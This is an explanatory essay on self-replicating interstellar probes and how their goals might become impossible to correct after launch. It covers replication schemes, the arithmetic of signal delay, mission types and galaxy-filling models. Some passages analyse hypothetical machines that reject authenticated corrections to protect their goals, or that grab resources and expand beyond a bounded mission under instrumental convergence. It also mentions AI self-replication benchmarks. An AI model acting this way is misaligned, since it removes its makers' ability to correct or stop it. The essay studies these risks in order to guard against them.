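# Setting goals for self-replicating machines that cannot be corrected after launch

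## Self-replicating probes and how their instructions become final

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds working copies of itself from material it finds. After reaching another star, it would mine an asteroid or a moon, build more probes and send them on to further stars, where they would do the same. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could reproduce. Nobody has built one. Its main appeal is that the makers would pay for only the first probe, or the first few, and the probes would build all the rest using local rock and starlight.

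A self-replicating probe works unsupervised, years or centuries from the nearest human, so its makers have to decide in advance what it is for. They need to give it a *final goal*, which is something it pursues for its own sake rather than as a means. If a probe mines iron to build a copy, and builds copies to survey more planets, then surveying planets is its final goal. *Value specification* is the job of putting what the makers want into a form that a machine can act on. Engineers can watch an ordinary machine run and revise a poor specification. With self-replicating probes, the worry is *lock-in*, a state in which a goal or value will, with high probability, keep shaping events for a very long time and nobody can practically change it. Whether a launch leads to lock-in depends on how the machines copy their instructions and whether a correction can still reach them and take effect.

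### Von Neumann's scheme

A machine that builds a copy of itself needs a plan of itself. If the plan is one of the machine's parts, it has to include a plan of the plan, then a plan of that, and so on, so no finite plan can be complete. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann presented a solution in which the plan describes only the rest of the machine, and the machine copies the plan separately.

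Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, a paper by a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, divides the scheme into four parts:

- a **constructor**, which takes in raw material and builds whatever a description specifies;
- a **copier**, which duplicates any description;
- a **controller**, which runs the other two in the right order;
- a **stored description** of the constructor, copier and controller, which von Neumann pictured as a long tape.

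Replication then goes like this:

1. The controller feeds the description to the constructor. The constructor reads it as a set of instructions and builds a second constructor, copier and controller. This new machine has no description yet.
2. The controller gives the same description to the copier, which duplicates it symbol by symbol without acting on any of the symbols.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

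One round of replication is a *generation*, and the original machine is generation zero. The machine uses its description twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as a string of marks to copy. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, translating it into proteins and replicating it. Von Neumann described this double use before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

The copier duplicates the symbols on the tape without interpreting them, so it would copy a mistake in a probe's goal as faithfully as anything else, and every descendant would inherit it. Damage to one machine's body is less serious, since the child's body is built from the description. Von Neumann also allowed for an extra part of the machine that does everything unconnected with reproduction, and he saw that its description could change over generations while the machine kept reproducing. A probe's mission would be mostly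 in that part. A probe with a garbled description of its furnace probably leaves no descendants, but one with a garbled mission may leave as many as any other, unless the damage also removes its reason to make copies.

Von Neumann worked out the details for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell changes state according to the states of its neighbours. His colleague Arthur Burks finished the book after von Neumann's death and published it in 1966. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published a complete working version in 1995, on a slightly modified grid. Its body took up 6,329 cells and its tape 145,315, so the description was about 23 times as long as the body it described, and one replication took 63 billion steps. This work shows that machine reproduction is logically possible. On the grid, though, the constructor doesn't have to obtain or smelt materials, and nothing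 wears out.

### From the grid to a spacecraft

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, Freitas and Merkle (2004) found no evidence that von Neumann ever discussed sending a self-replicating machine to the stars. They credit the first proposal in the scientific literature to Michael Arbib, who asked in 1974, "What if they start to mutate?"

Robert Freitas, who co-wrote the survey, made the first quantitative engineering study in 1979 and 1980. He started from Project Daedalus, an existing design for an uncrewed fusion-powered craft that would fly past another star, and added everything it would need to reproduce. His probe carries a 443-ton "seed" of mining robots, chemical processors, fabricators, assembly robots and a central computer. The computer has six redundant data caches to store the machine's description of itself reliably. At its destination, the seed builds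 more of itself until it becomes a large factory. The factory then builds new probes, each with its own seed, and launches them. A finished probe has a dry mass of 107,000 tons, about that of an oil supertanker, and carries some ten million tons of fusion fuel.

This design is usually said to take about 500 years to replicate, which is close to what its growth rate implies. The seed doubles in mass every 53.7 years, so in eight doublings, or 430 years, it grows from 443 tons to about 113,000 tons, roughly the dry mass of one probe.

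NASA studied a nearer target, a self-replicating factory on the Moon. Freitas and Merkle recount that a NASA workshop in 1979 compared two ways of making a million tons of solar cells from a 100-ton payload on the lunar surface. A payload that only made solar cells would need 6,000 years, while one that first made copies of itself would need less than 20. The following summer, four participants in a NASA study at the University of Santa Clara, including Freitas, left their assigned team to work on full self-replication. They proposed a reprogrammable factory, either autonomous or under remote control, and a three-stage development programme. In the first stage, a computer and robot arms would assemble another computer and set of arms from ready-made units. In the second, they would do the same from smaller components, and in the third, machines would make the components. NASA never funded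 the programme. If it had, correcting the factory's instructions would have been routine, since a radio signal reaches the Moon in a little over a second.

### How near the machines are in 2026

Ellery thinks self-replicating probes are near. He argues that nearly any machine is an arrangement of electric motors and the electronics that control them, so a 3D printer that could make both from asteroid material could make any machine, including another printer. His group has printed a prototype DC motor, which still needs some assembly by hand, and has deposited molten aluminium onto silicone plastic, a step towards printing a conductor and its insulation together. For the electronics, he proposes vacuum tubes instead of chips, because a tube needs only a few materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass, while chipmaking needs very tightly controlled conditions. Tubes are bulky, and he hopes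 to overcome this by wiring them as analogue neural networks. The group had not printed any tubes when the paper appeared.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, again calls self-replication a near-term capability and suggests it may come before interstellar propulsion. In both papers he also uses this claim to support an argument about aliens. In 2022 he reasoned that if humans are about to build such probes, other civilisations should have done so long ago, and that the lack of any sign of them suggests there are no such civilisations. In 2025 he argued instead for searching the Moon and the asteroids for traces that a visiting probe may have left. Both arguments are stronger the nearer the technology is, which is some reason to read "imminent" with caution.

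*A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, July 2026) argues that the hardest part of the problem lies in mining and manufacture, which discussions of these probes tend to cover in a single sentence. Marinko, a metallurgist with a background in industrial process engineering, argues that digging up an asteroid is easy enough, but concentrating the useful elements normally relies on gravity, water or air. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, and making a lining takes a furnace. The probe also needs high *closure*, the fraction of its own components that a system can make. By Marinko's account, the 1980 NASA study assumed closure of 90 to 96 per cent, with the remainder sent from home as "vitamins". The missing few per cent are the hardest components to make: semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and wire insulation. The probe must also arrive in working order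 after a voyage of tens of thousands of years, while engineers have only about fifty years of experience with machines in deep space, from the Voyager craft.

Three days later, after readers objected, Marinko conceded some points in *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026). He accepted that carbon is plentiful in space (some meteorites are 3 to 5 per cent organic matter), though it still needs concentrating. He also accepted that a magnetic field can hold and melt nickel-iron without a crucible. However, extracting metal from its oxide still requires a hot, closed, lined vessel, and he had no answer on semiconductors. One reader had pointed out that life replicates perfectly well. Marinko replied that life does this by tolerating enormous error, losing most of its offspring and taking billions of years, and that a probe that has to build to tight tolerances within decades cannot do the same.

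Ellery had already addressed some of these objections on paper. He gives a chain of chemical reactions for turning asteroid minerals into metals, glass, ceramics and silicone insulation, and he uses vacuum tubes to avoid the semiconductor problem. The objection about ageing also depends largely on speed. At a tenth of light speed, a five-light-year trip takes fifty years, about as long as Voyager has lasted, although dust does more damage at that speed. But nobody has demonstrated a machine that makes all its own parts from raw rock, even on Earth with engineers standing by. Marinko agrees that physics does not forbid it, and he has started a public audit of a hypothetical probe, Project Hephaistos, that will list every part the probe cannot make. On present evidence, self-replicating probes seem possible, but not soon.

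Closure also affects control. Another reader had suggested a mother-factory that travels from star to star building simpler probes, with a stock of the parts it cannot make. Marinko observed that such a ship stops building when the stock runs out, so the number of copies is the stock divided by the amount each copy uses. If the makers load a tonne of chips and each copy takes ten kilograms, they get at most a hundred copies, whatever goes wrong with the instructions. Full closure would make the scheme work, but it would also remove the simplest way to limit the number of probes.

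SpaceX's ambition to build self-replicating probes so far consists of a remark by Elon Musk. In June 2026 Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, asked publicly whether SpaceX should build a von Neumann probe. Musk replied that the first one would be a large number of Optimus robots, the humanoid machines that Tesla is developing, together with solar panels. The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026) presented this as a plan, but the exchange included no design, budget or date.

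Software can copy itself too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from the third quarter of 2025 for RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI model would need to spread copies of itself across the internet. Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But the institute thought the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions and had no evidence of any trying to replicate unprompted.

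### When a correction can still arrive

If the makers find a mistake in a probe's instructions some time after launch, they can still reach it with a correction sent by radio or laser. Simple arithmetic shows this, although people often assume that the probe is by then out of reach.

Let the probe travel at a steady fraction *b* of light speed, and let the signal leave home *T* years after launch. Measure time in years since launch and distance in light years. At time *t* the probe has covered *bt* and the signal has covered *t* − *T*. The signal catches up when these are equal:

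*t* − *T* = *bt*, which gives *t* = *T*/(1 − *b*).

If a correction is sent 1,000 years after launch, a probe travelling at a tenth of light speed receives it in year 1,111. A probe at half light speed receives it in year 2,000, and one at 0.99 of light speed receives it in year 100,000. By then the last probe has travelled 99,000 light years, about the width of the Milky Way. (Its onboard clocks run slow at that speed and would show about 14,000 years.) The delay grows steeply as the probe's speed approaches that of light, but it stays finite for any lower speed.

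That assumes the makers find the mistake by themselves. If they learn of it from the probe, the report must first travel home. A fault at time *t*, when the probe is at distance *bt*, becomes known at home at *t*(1 + *b*), and a correction sent at once reaches the probe at *t*(1 + *b*)/(1 − *b*). For a fault in year 1,000, the correction arrives in year 1,222 if the probe travels at a tenth of light speed, and in year 199,000 if it travels at 0.99 of light speed.

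A self-replicating probe advances more slowly than these figures suggest because it stops to make copies. The signal has to overtake the *frontier*, the outer edge of the region that the probes have reached. If the probes make hops of 5 light years at one hundredth of light speed, each flight takes 500 years. Making copies at each stop takes another 500 years, as in Freitas's design, so the frontier moves 5 light years every 1,000 years, or 0.005 of light speed. In year 10,000, after ten generations, the frontier is 50 light years from home, and a correction sent from home that year reaches it in about year 10,050.

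So ten thousand years of neglect add only fifty years of delay. The result depends heavily on the copying time, which Ellery expects to be a few years at most. In the table, the hops are still 5 light-years, and the makers send their correction in year 10,000.

| Cruising speed (fraction of light speed) | Copying time | Frontier speed (fraction of light speed) | Correction arrives | Generations while the signal is in flight |
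|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 years | 0.005 | year 10,050 | less than 1 |
| 0.1 | 500 years | 0.009 | year 10,092 | less than 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 years | 0.091 | year 11,000 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 5 years | 0.50 | year 19,900 | 985 |

If probes spend 500 years copying themselves at each stop, the frontier cannot move faster than a hundredth of light speed, however good their engines are. Quick copying removes that limit, but it also means more generations are built to the old instructions during the delay. The last column is probably more useful than the arrival date for judging how dangerous a mistake is.

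The number of machines that need correcting grows too. Ellery assumes that every probe makes two copies per generation and carries on working, so the population triples each time and ten generations give about 59,000 probes. He calculates that the probes would reach the whole Galaxy in 24 generations, with 424 billion machines, but this is based on the number of machines rather than the distance they must travel. His early journeys cover ten light years, taking 100 years at a tenth of light speed. In steps of that size, a line of descent would take about 10,000 generations to cross the Galaxy. It could do so in 24 only if the later probes flew past thousands of stars at a time. Any estimate of how often the instructions get copied before a correction arrives therefore depends on whether the generations are counted by number of machines or by distance.

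Within a galaxy, distance delays correction but does not make the probes' instructions final. Ellery estimates that filling the Galaxy would take about a million years. Even if the makers sent a new instruction only after the frontier had reached the far side, 100,000 light years away, it would arrive 100,000 years later. The delay may still do great harm, since a late correction cannot restore a moon that the probes have already taken apart.

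### What does make them final

The plainest reason a probe's instructions become final is that it cannot take in a correction. To do so, it needs a receiver that is switched on and pointing roughly the right way, memory it can overwrite, and a way to check who sent the message. Ellery's paper says that self-replicating machines need never become obsolete, since their makers can broadcast new designs for them to upload. But a few paragraphs earlier it recommends storing the control system in read-only form so that the probe cannot learn its way into uncontrolled behaviour or depart from its programmed instructions. A designer might do both by storing the mission in read-only memory and the engineering plans in writable memory, but then the protection that keeps errors out of the mission would also stop the makers from correcting it.

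Authorisation can fail even when the hardware works. A probe that obeyed every signal could be redirected by anyone, so its makers would presumably give it something like a cryptographic key for recognising their signals. If they later lose their half of the key, or if the probe's half changes in copying, the probe cannot distinguish a genuine correction from a forgery. This seems more likely on longer missions. In the slow example above, the makers would have to keep a secret safe and usable for ten thousand years, about twice as long as writing has existed.

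A probe may also receive and authenticate the correction but reject it, because changing its goal could make the current goal less likely to be achieved. A *corrigible* system lets those entitled to do so correct it or shut it down. Every generation of copies must be corrigible, because a single lineage that isn't can keep replicating after all the others have stopped.

There may also be nobody left to send a correction. Ellery notes that a civilisation only has to last long enough to launch its probes, which would go on spreading through the Galaxy after it had gone. This strengthens his argument about aliens, because it means that short-lived civilisations should have left probes too. It also gives anyone setting the probes' goal a reason to be careful. Even if the senders survive, they could lose interest, or no longer have the transmitter or the records of what they launched. In all these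 cases, no message would be sent, even though a signal could still reach the probes.

Physics does set a limit between distant galaxies. The expansion of space is speeding up, so a signal sent today will never reach some galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) puts the boundary at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are now, and calls everything inside it the affectable universe. The radius shrinks by about one light year per year, so about three of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within it pass out of reach each year. Once a galaxy has crossed the boundary, a correction sent from home can no longer reach probes that settled there earlier. The simple formula for catching a moving probe does not apply at these distances, because it assumes that space stays the same size while the signal travels.

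Two-way communication has a shorter range than a one-way message. Ord shows that a craft travelling at practically light speed can go no further than half the radius of the affectable universe, about 8.25 billion light years, and still get a report back to Earth. A correction that answers the report must cross the same distance a third time, so by the same reasoning it can reach the craft only within a third of the radius, or 5.5 billion light years. Slower probes use more of the available time on the way out, which reduces the limit for corrections to about 4.1 billion light years at half light speed.

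These limits are not urgent on a human timescale. Ord estimates that neighbouring groups of galaxies will lose contact with each other only after about 150 billion years, which leaves time for hundreds of round-trip messages. He describes the period until then as the time to set distant outposts off in a good direction, because afterwards each is on its own. The figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, and Ord says the limits may not hold if that model is wrong. The limits don't affect missions that stay within the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies, because gravity will hold these together despite the expansion. The instructions for such a mission could still become final, even at a distance of five light years, if a receiver fails, a key is lost, a probe refuses new instructions or the home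 planet stops transmitting.

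## Choosing the mission: observation, contact, preservation, control or expansion

A probe's makers may lose the ability to change its instructions soon after launch, so their choice of mission largely determines how much harm a mistake can do. Most proposed missions for interstellar probes fall under five headings: observing other stars, contacting whoever lives there, preserving the makers' own knowledge and life, controlling what else arises in the Galaxy, and expanding into it and using its matter and energy. These missions differ in what the probes must build at each star and in whether the work ever ends.

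| Mission | What counts as success | What the probe builds | When it can stop | What happens to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A report reaches home | Instruments and a transmitter | After reporting | At most a little mining |
| Contact | Somebody answers | A long-lived listening post | After the conversation, if there is one | Little, until somebody answers |
| Preservation | An archive or a living population survives | Vaults, repair equipment, perhaps habitats | Once enough copies exist, apart from upkeep | Little for an archive; a new biosphere for seeded life |
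| Control | No rival or unwanted life appears | Sentries and weapons | Never | The probes suppress or kill any inhabitants |
| Expansion | The makers gain the use of matter and energy | Solar collectors, factories, computers, launchers | When nothing usable is left within reach | The probes take it apart and rebuild it |

### Observation and contact

A survey probe has to reach its target, observe it and send home what it finds. Robert Freitas described such an arrival in his book *Xenology*. The probe scans its target from half a light year away, while still moving at a tenth of light speed, then corrects its course and starts its braking engines. It then looks for the faint glow of starlight on dust, which marks the plane where the planets orbit, and steers into that plane.

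A survey may not need self-replication at all. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe cruising at one hundredth of light speed. Its kinetic energy is about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which a square kilometre of solar collector in space near Earth could gather in nine hours at perfect efficiency. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. One such probe for every star would total 2.5 billion tonnes, the mass of an asteroid a little over a kilometre across, and their combined kinetic energy would equal about two years of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. These figures leave out braking, launch equipment and losses on the way, and the last probes would take millions of years to arrive. Still, they suggest that self-replication mainly saves the makers manufacturing work, and that a factory at home could build every probe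 needed for nearby stars.

A 10-kilogram probe could hardly send a detectable signal across the Galaxy, so other probes would have to relay its report from star to star. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested such relays in 1960. They complicate the stopping rule, because a probe that has finished its own survey must keep working to pass on other probes' reports.

In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, Bracewell (1960) mainly proposed a messenger probe. He asked how an advanced civilisation a hundred light years away would try to find us. It would have about a thousand suitable stars to consider, and he doubted that it would run a thousand powerful transmitters for years on the small chance of a reply. He thought it would instead send a modest probe to each star. The probe would orbit where temperatures suit life, run on starlight and carry armour against meteorites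 and radiation. A nearby probe has a great advantage because a radio signal weakens with the square of distance. If both broadcast equally in all directions, a one-watt transmitter as far from us as the Sun gives as strong a signal as a 40-million-megawatt transmitter a hundred light years away.

The probe would first listen for local radio signals and then repeat them. This would ensure that it used a wavelength that passes through the atmosphere and is already in use. People on the ground would hear an echo, delayed by seconds or minutes. If they sent the echo back, that would confirm that someone was listening, and the probe would run some tests and begin its message. Bracewell pointed out that two physicists had reported unexplained echoes like these in 1928.

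Bracewell's probes did not copy themselves, though Centauri Dreams' *Why Fill a Galaxy with Self-Reproducing Probes?* (2022) describes messengers that would. In either case, it is hard to know how long a probe should wait. Bracewell noted that for most of the Earth's history nobody would have been here to answer. He calculated that if the Galaxy had ten million civilisations more advanced than ours, the nearest would be about 100 light years away and the average one would last five million years. If it had only a thousand, the nearest would be 2,000 light years away and the average one would last 500 years, which he considered too short for interstellar traffic. A messenger might therefore have to keep itself working for millions of years to make contact with a society that lasts a few centuries.

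Bracewell later suggested a cheaper probe that would simply fly through the system, according to daviddarling.info. It needs no braking engine, and its visit is certain to end. But at a tenth of light speed it would cross a planetary system the size of ours in under four days, so it could make contact only if somebody was listening during that time. A probe that stays has a much better chance of making contact, but no obvious point at which to stop trying. If it succeeds, it may change the society it talks to, and it can't wait for advice from home on what to say.

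### Preservation

Ivliev, an independent researcher with a doctorate in mathematical economics, proposes small probes that would serve mainly as backups. He argues that a civilisation confined to one planetary system can lose everything in a single catastrophe. Once its machines can run industry in space without supervision, which he guesses is 50 to 200 years away for humanity, it can send copies of its scientific records, culture and genomes elsewhere with few resources. The probes would be dormant most of the time and hard to detect. They could use airless bodies, observe living worlds without landing, and seed life only on sterile ones.

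Ivliev presents this partly as a reply to the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, who published an article on the subject in a Russian science newspaper in May 2026. By Ivliev's account, Popov expects that as civilisations become too complex for people to manage, they will delegate big decisions to AI. A rational AI would then see no point in Galactic expansion if the main motives for it were prestige and romance. Ivliev accepts that such an AI would reject an empire, but replies that what is rational depends on the goal. An AI with the goal of preserving life and knowledge would have good reason to send backups. That seems right, so the makers still have to choose the goal, because rationality alone doesn't determine whether an AI expands.

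Ivliev puts his case as an inequality. Let *V* be the value that a civilisation places on its own survival and heritage, *p* the probability per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy it without a backup, and *c* the cost of the probes. Sending them is rational if

*pV* > *c*.

Since *c* is tiny, even a small *p* is enough. But the inequality leaves out the probability *q* that a backup survives and somebody can use it, and the expected harm *H* from the probes. With both included, the condition becomes *pqV* > *c* + *H*. When *c* is close to zero, the decision depends on *H*, and energy estimates provide little information about it.

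Ivliev proposes bounded replication to address the danger. Each probe would make two or three others, giving between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. He describes this as well below full self-replication. However, Ellery's probes also make only two copies each, and they still reach hundreds of billions. Limiting the copies per probe slows the growth but doesn't end it. The limit has to come from a cap on generations, or from the makers' authority to switch off each probe, which Ivliev assumes they keep.

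A backup mission could avoid the problem because it needs few probes. Suppose each archive has a one-in-ten chance of surviving and they fail independently. The chance that all *n* archives fail is 0.9ⁿ, so 44 archives give a 99 per cent chance that at least one survives, and 132 give a 99.9999 per cent chance. Archives of the same design may share a fault, which more copies wouldn't fix. Ivliev counts roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. Sending one of his probes to each would take less energy than the Earth receives from the Sun in three seconds, and none of them would have to reproduce. A reader of Centauri Dreams suggested much the same arrangement, in which machines copy themselves under control at home and those sent out are unable to reproduce.

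Seeding planets with life is harder to limit. Some writers, including the physicist Gregory Matloff, think that if life turns out to be very rare, spreading it is a duty or at least a worthwhile aim. The probe could shut down after delivering its microbes, but the microbes would go on reproducing and evolving, and nobody could call them back.

### Control

A control mission is meant to prevent something, which might be rival civilisations, other people's probes or, at the extreme, any life at all. The probe has to leave a sentry at every star, with enough industry to overpower whatever appears there. The mission can never end, because a planet that is lifeless now may have inhabitants in a billion years.

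The best-known version comes from Fred Saberhagen's fiction about "berserkers", machines that sterilise planets just as advanced life begins to appear. In 1983 the scientist and novelist David Brin discussed a similar idea in *The Great Silence*, a review of possible reasons astronomers have found no sign of aliens. He called the machines "deadly probes" and pointed out that a single civilisation would only have to launch them once to silence the Galaxy. The suggestion that this has already happened is now called the Berserker hypothesis.

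Evidence from our solar system weighs weakly against this hypothesis. People have been broadcasting by radio for about a century, and a sentry in the solar system would have had time to respond. Centauri Dreams concludes that there are probably no such probes nearby, but allows that one might not yet classify us as advanced. Anyone defending the hypothesis must also explain why a machine built to prevent rivals would leave a living planet alone for over three billion years.

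A sentry probe built to control rivals may be unable to tell them from its makers' descendants. After ten thousand years, those descendants might use unfamiliar technology and have lost the key that identifies them, so the sentry could treat them as it treats everyone else. Even the mildest form of control, guarding against other self-replicating probes, may not work. Sagan and Newman suggested in 1983 that some civilisations would build machines to prey on such probes, but Duncan Forgan later found that predators would not generally reduce the number of probes by much (cited in Kipping, 2026, *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*).

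### Expansion

An expansion mission uses the matter and energy of other star systems for its makers' purposes. The probe would surround a star with solar collectors, take asteroids or planets apart for material, and build whatever the makers value.

Centauri Dreams reports several motives that Matloff has suggested for filling a galaxy with probes. They include a wish to outlast death, the reproduction of the species (using embryos or copies of minds stored in computers), and the building of structures large enough to alter the course of cosmic evolution. Only the last clearly needs unlimited expansion. An archive might satisfy the wish to outlast death, and Centauri Dreams doubts that a civilisation used to lasting for aeons would have that wish.

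In a 2018 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman makes a financial case for colonizing other stars. A probe that built solar collectors around a star like the Sun could harvest about 10²⁵ times the energy of its voyage over the star's lifetime. The colony could use that energy for research and send home results, designs and entertainment by radio, with physical goods following more slowly. But the long delay reduces the present value of these returns. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, a payment due in a hundred years is worth 4.8 per cent of its face value today, and at 7 per cent it is worth 0.07 per cent. Shulman concludes that a mission at a tenth of light speed could comfortably recover the energy invested in it at current market rates. At a hundredth of light speed, the nearest stars are about 500 years away. A 7 per cent rate then divides the return by roughly 6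 × 10¹⁵, which approximately cancels the surplus from a year of the star's entire output.

These are ratios of energy, and investors at home gain only from what comes back. Shulman recognises that the makers would need property rights that hold across light years and centuries, which he thinks might require extraordinarily stable AI. If the colony were independent and only traded with the solar system, everyone at home would benefit whether or not they had paid for the probes, so few people would have a reason to pay. The financial case for expansion therefore assumes that the probes' descendants still work for the people who launched them.

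The best-known estimate of the energy needed for expansion comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). They calculated that about six hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to start colonising every galaxy within reach. Fixed launchers at home would accelerate the probes, so each would carry only the fuel it needed to stop. The self-copying part, which they call the replicator, would weigh 30 grams. They defend this figure by pointing out that the smallest acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak, which uses sunlight to make more acorns.

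Braking accounts for most of the mass. If the probe travels at a fraction *b* of light speed, and its engine's effective exhaust speed is a fraction *w* of light speed, the relativistic rocket equation gives the ratio of launch mass to arriving mass as

*m*₀/*m*₁ = [(1 + *b*)/(1 − *b*)]^(1/(2*w*)).

A fission rocket has a *w* of about 0.04, so stopping from half light speed takes about a million kilograms at launch for every kilogram that arrives. At Ivliev's one hundredth of light speed, stopping with the same engine would add less than a third to the mass. The table gives Armstrong and Sandberg's three designs. The numbers of galaxies come from *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, a summary of their paper on the forum LessWrong. The energies are calculated from the masses and speeds.

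| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Braking engine | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Kinetic energy of one probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules |
| 0.8 | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 9.0 × 10²⁰ joules |
| 0.99 | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.13 billion | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules |

Sending one probe to each galaxy would take between half a minute and half an hour of the Sun's output, depending on the design. Six hours of output would also cover losses at launch and spare probes, since some will hit dust on the way.

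The headline energy figure depends on a replicator mass of only 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes, roughly the mass of Freitas's seed, as the upper limit. With a replicator that heavy and fission braking, each probe would weigh about 500 million tonnes at launch, and sending one to each of the 116 million galaxies would take about 70 years of the Sun's entire output. That is still a modest amount of energy for a civilisation that can harness a star, but it is a hundred thousand times the headline figure. Marinko's doubts about furnaces and semiconductors are a stronger objection to a 30-gram factory than to a 500-tonne one.

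### Why other missions may turn into expansion

Choosing observation or preservation may not avoid these problems. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources, protect themselves and keep their goals unchanged, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The idea is called *instrumental convergence* because the same intermediate steps are useful for many different final goals.

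Suppose a probe chooses actions by estimating how well each would serve its final goal. More matter would give it more instruments, shielding, spare parts and computers, and more energy would let it run them. Whatever the goal is, some of these will usually make success a little more likely, as will removing anything that might interfere. If the benefit of gathering matter outweighs the effort and resources required, the probe will gather it, even though acquiring matter is not part of its final goal. Self-replication makes the effort and resources required very small. Bostrom observed that a system able to build von Neumann probes could reach resources far beyond its home, so an extremely wide range of final goals would give it a reason to colonise in every direction.

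The argument covers only machines that choose actions for their effects. A probe that followed a fixed list of steps and then shut down would have no use for extra resources. But a probe has to mine unfamiliar rock and repair unexpected damage years from any help, so a fixed list probably wouldn't be enough. The argument also assumes that a bit more certainty, or a bit more of whatever the probe's goal specifies, is always worth having, and whether that is true depends on how the makers word the goal.

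### Three ways to word a survey

If 10-kilogram probes survey the Galaxy's 250 billion stars with the goal "observe each star once and report", they use 10 kilograms of material at each star, plus whatever goes into the factories they build along the way.

Probes with the goal "observe each star for ever" would need replacing as they wear out. If each probe lasts a thousand years, a billion years of watching would use up a million probes at each star. Together they would weigh 10,000 tonnes, about the mass of a boulder 20 metres across, and recycling would reduce the material needed. But stars eventually burn out, so a probe that took the goal literally would have a reason to keep its star burning, which would mean engineering on the scale of the star itself.

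The goal "be as certain as possible of each observation" sounds the most scientific, and it requires by far the most matter. Averaging *n* independent measurements divides the random error by the square root of *n*, so cutting the error to a thousandth takes a million instruments. At 10 kilograms each, they have a total mass of 10,000 tonnes. Cutting the error to a trillionth takes 10²⁴ instruments with a total mass of 10²⁵ kilograms, more than the Earth's. Some error always remains, so another instrument would always reduce it a little.

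A natural objection to the convergence argument is that if a finite amount of work can satisfy a goal, a machine that has done the work gains nothing by expanding. For example, a probe that has observed its star and reported has no use for a second asteroid.

That is correct if the probe treats the job as finished. Suppose instead that it always picks the action that makes success most likely. After reporting, it might be 99.9 per cent sure that it surveyed the right star with working instruments. A second set of instruments could raise this to 99.99 per cent, so it builds one, and then a third. It now behaves as if its goal were to be as certain as possible, although its makers asked for a single observation. Bostrom later made the same point with a machine that has to produce exactly one million paperclips and keeps recounting them.

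"Report" causes a similar problem. If success means that someone at home has received the report, a probe that gets no acknowledgement has a reason to build a bigger transmitter, even though there may be nobody left to reply. Defining success as sending the report three times at a stated power lets the probe finish whether or not anyone is listening.

The makers could tell the probe to stop once it is 99 per cent sure. This gives it a stopping point but doesn't restrict how it gets there, and because copies are easy to make, it might use far more matter than necessary. The makers could also limit the effort to one 10-kilogram probe for each star and ten years of observation, followed by permanent shutdown. Some probes would fail, leaving gaps in the survey. The objection therefore holds for a goal that limits both the effort and the result, if the makers will accept those gaps.

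### How few launches would fill half the universe

Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University who was interested in aliens, has worked out what happens if probes have no such limit. If a few launches would have filled the universe by now, Earth's being untouched suggests that such launches are extremely rare. The same calculation shows how far the consequences of one launch can spread.

His model has three parameters: the rate at which galaxies launch expanding probes, the speed of the frontier, and the earliest possible launch time. A galaxy becomes "infected" if someone inside it launches probes or if a frontier arrives from outside, and from then on it sends out its own frontier in all directions.

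The model is simplest in a universe of fixed size. Let λ be the launch rate per galaxy, *n* the number of galaxies per unit volume, *u* the speed of the frontier and *T* the time since launches became possible. The infected fraction is 1 − e^(−*X*), where

*X* = λ*T* + (π/3)*n*λ*u*³*T*⁴.

The term λ*T* counts launches within a galaxy, and the other term counts frontiers arriving from elsewhere. The arrivals term grows as the fourth power of time, because each frontier fills a volume that grows as the cube of time and new launches keep adding frontiers. If frontiers move at a tenth of light speed and launches are possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, the arrivals term is about 240,000 times λ*T*. Half the galaxies are infected when *X* reaches 0.69, which takes roughly one launch for every 350,000 galaxies.

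The real universe has been expanding, so galaxies used to be closer together and early frontiers reached more of them. With expansion included, Kipping finds that one launch per million galaxies, or about one per 100 quadrillion stars, is enough to fill half the universe by today. If launches became possible only after 7.3 billion years, his most cautious assumption, it takes one per 240,000 galaxies. If the frontier moves at almost the speed of light, one per billion galaxies is enough. Filling 99.9 per cent of the universe takes only ten times as many launches as filling half.

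We can't tell from these figures how many launches there have been. People could only have evolved in an untouched region, so, as Kipping discusses, our existence is weak evidence about how much of the universe is untouched. He concedes that the model is extremely simple, but defends it as a baseline and invites others to add different behaviours and mutations.

For choosing a mission, the model's most important assumption is that the probes never stop. Infection is permanent, and the frontier never slows down. If the makers had instead given their probes a rule never to leave their own galaxy, the term for frontiers arriving from outside would disappear, leaving only λ*T*. The same number of launches would then fill one galaxy in a million instead of one in two. The rule would have to hold in every line of descent for billions of years, because a single lineage that lost it would start a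 new frontier.

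## Whose values to send, and how firmly to fix them

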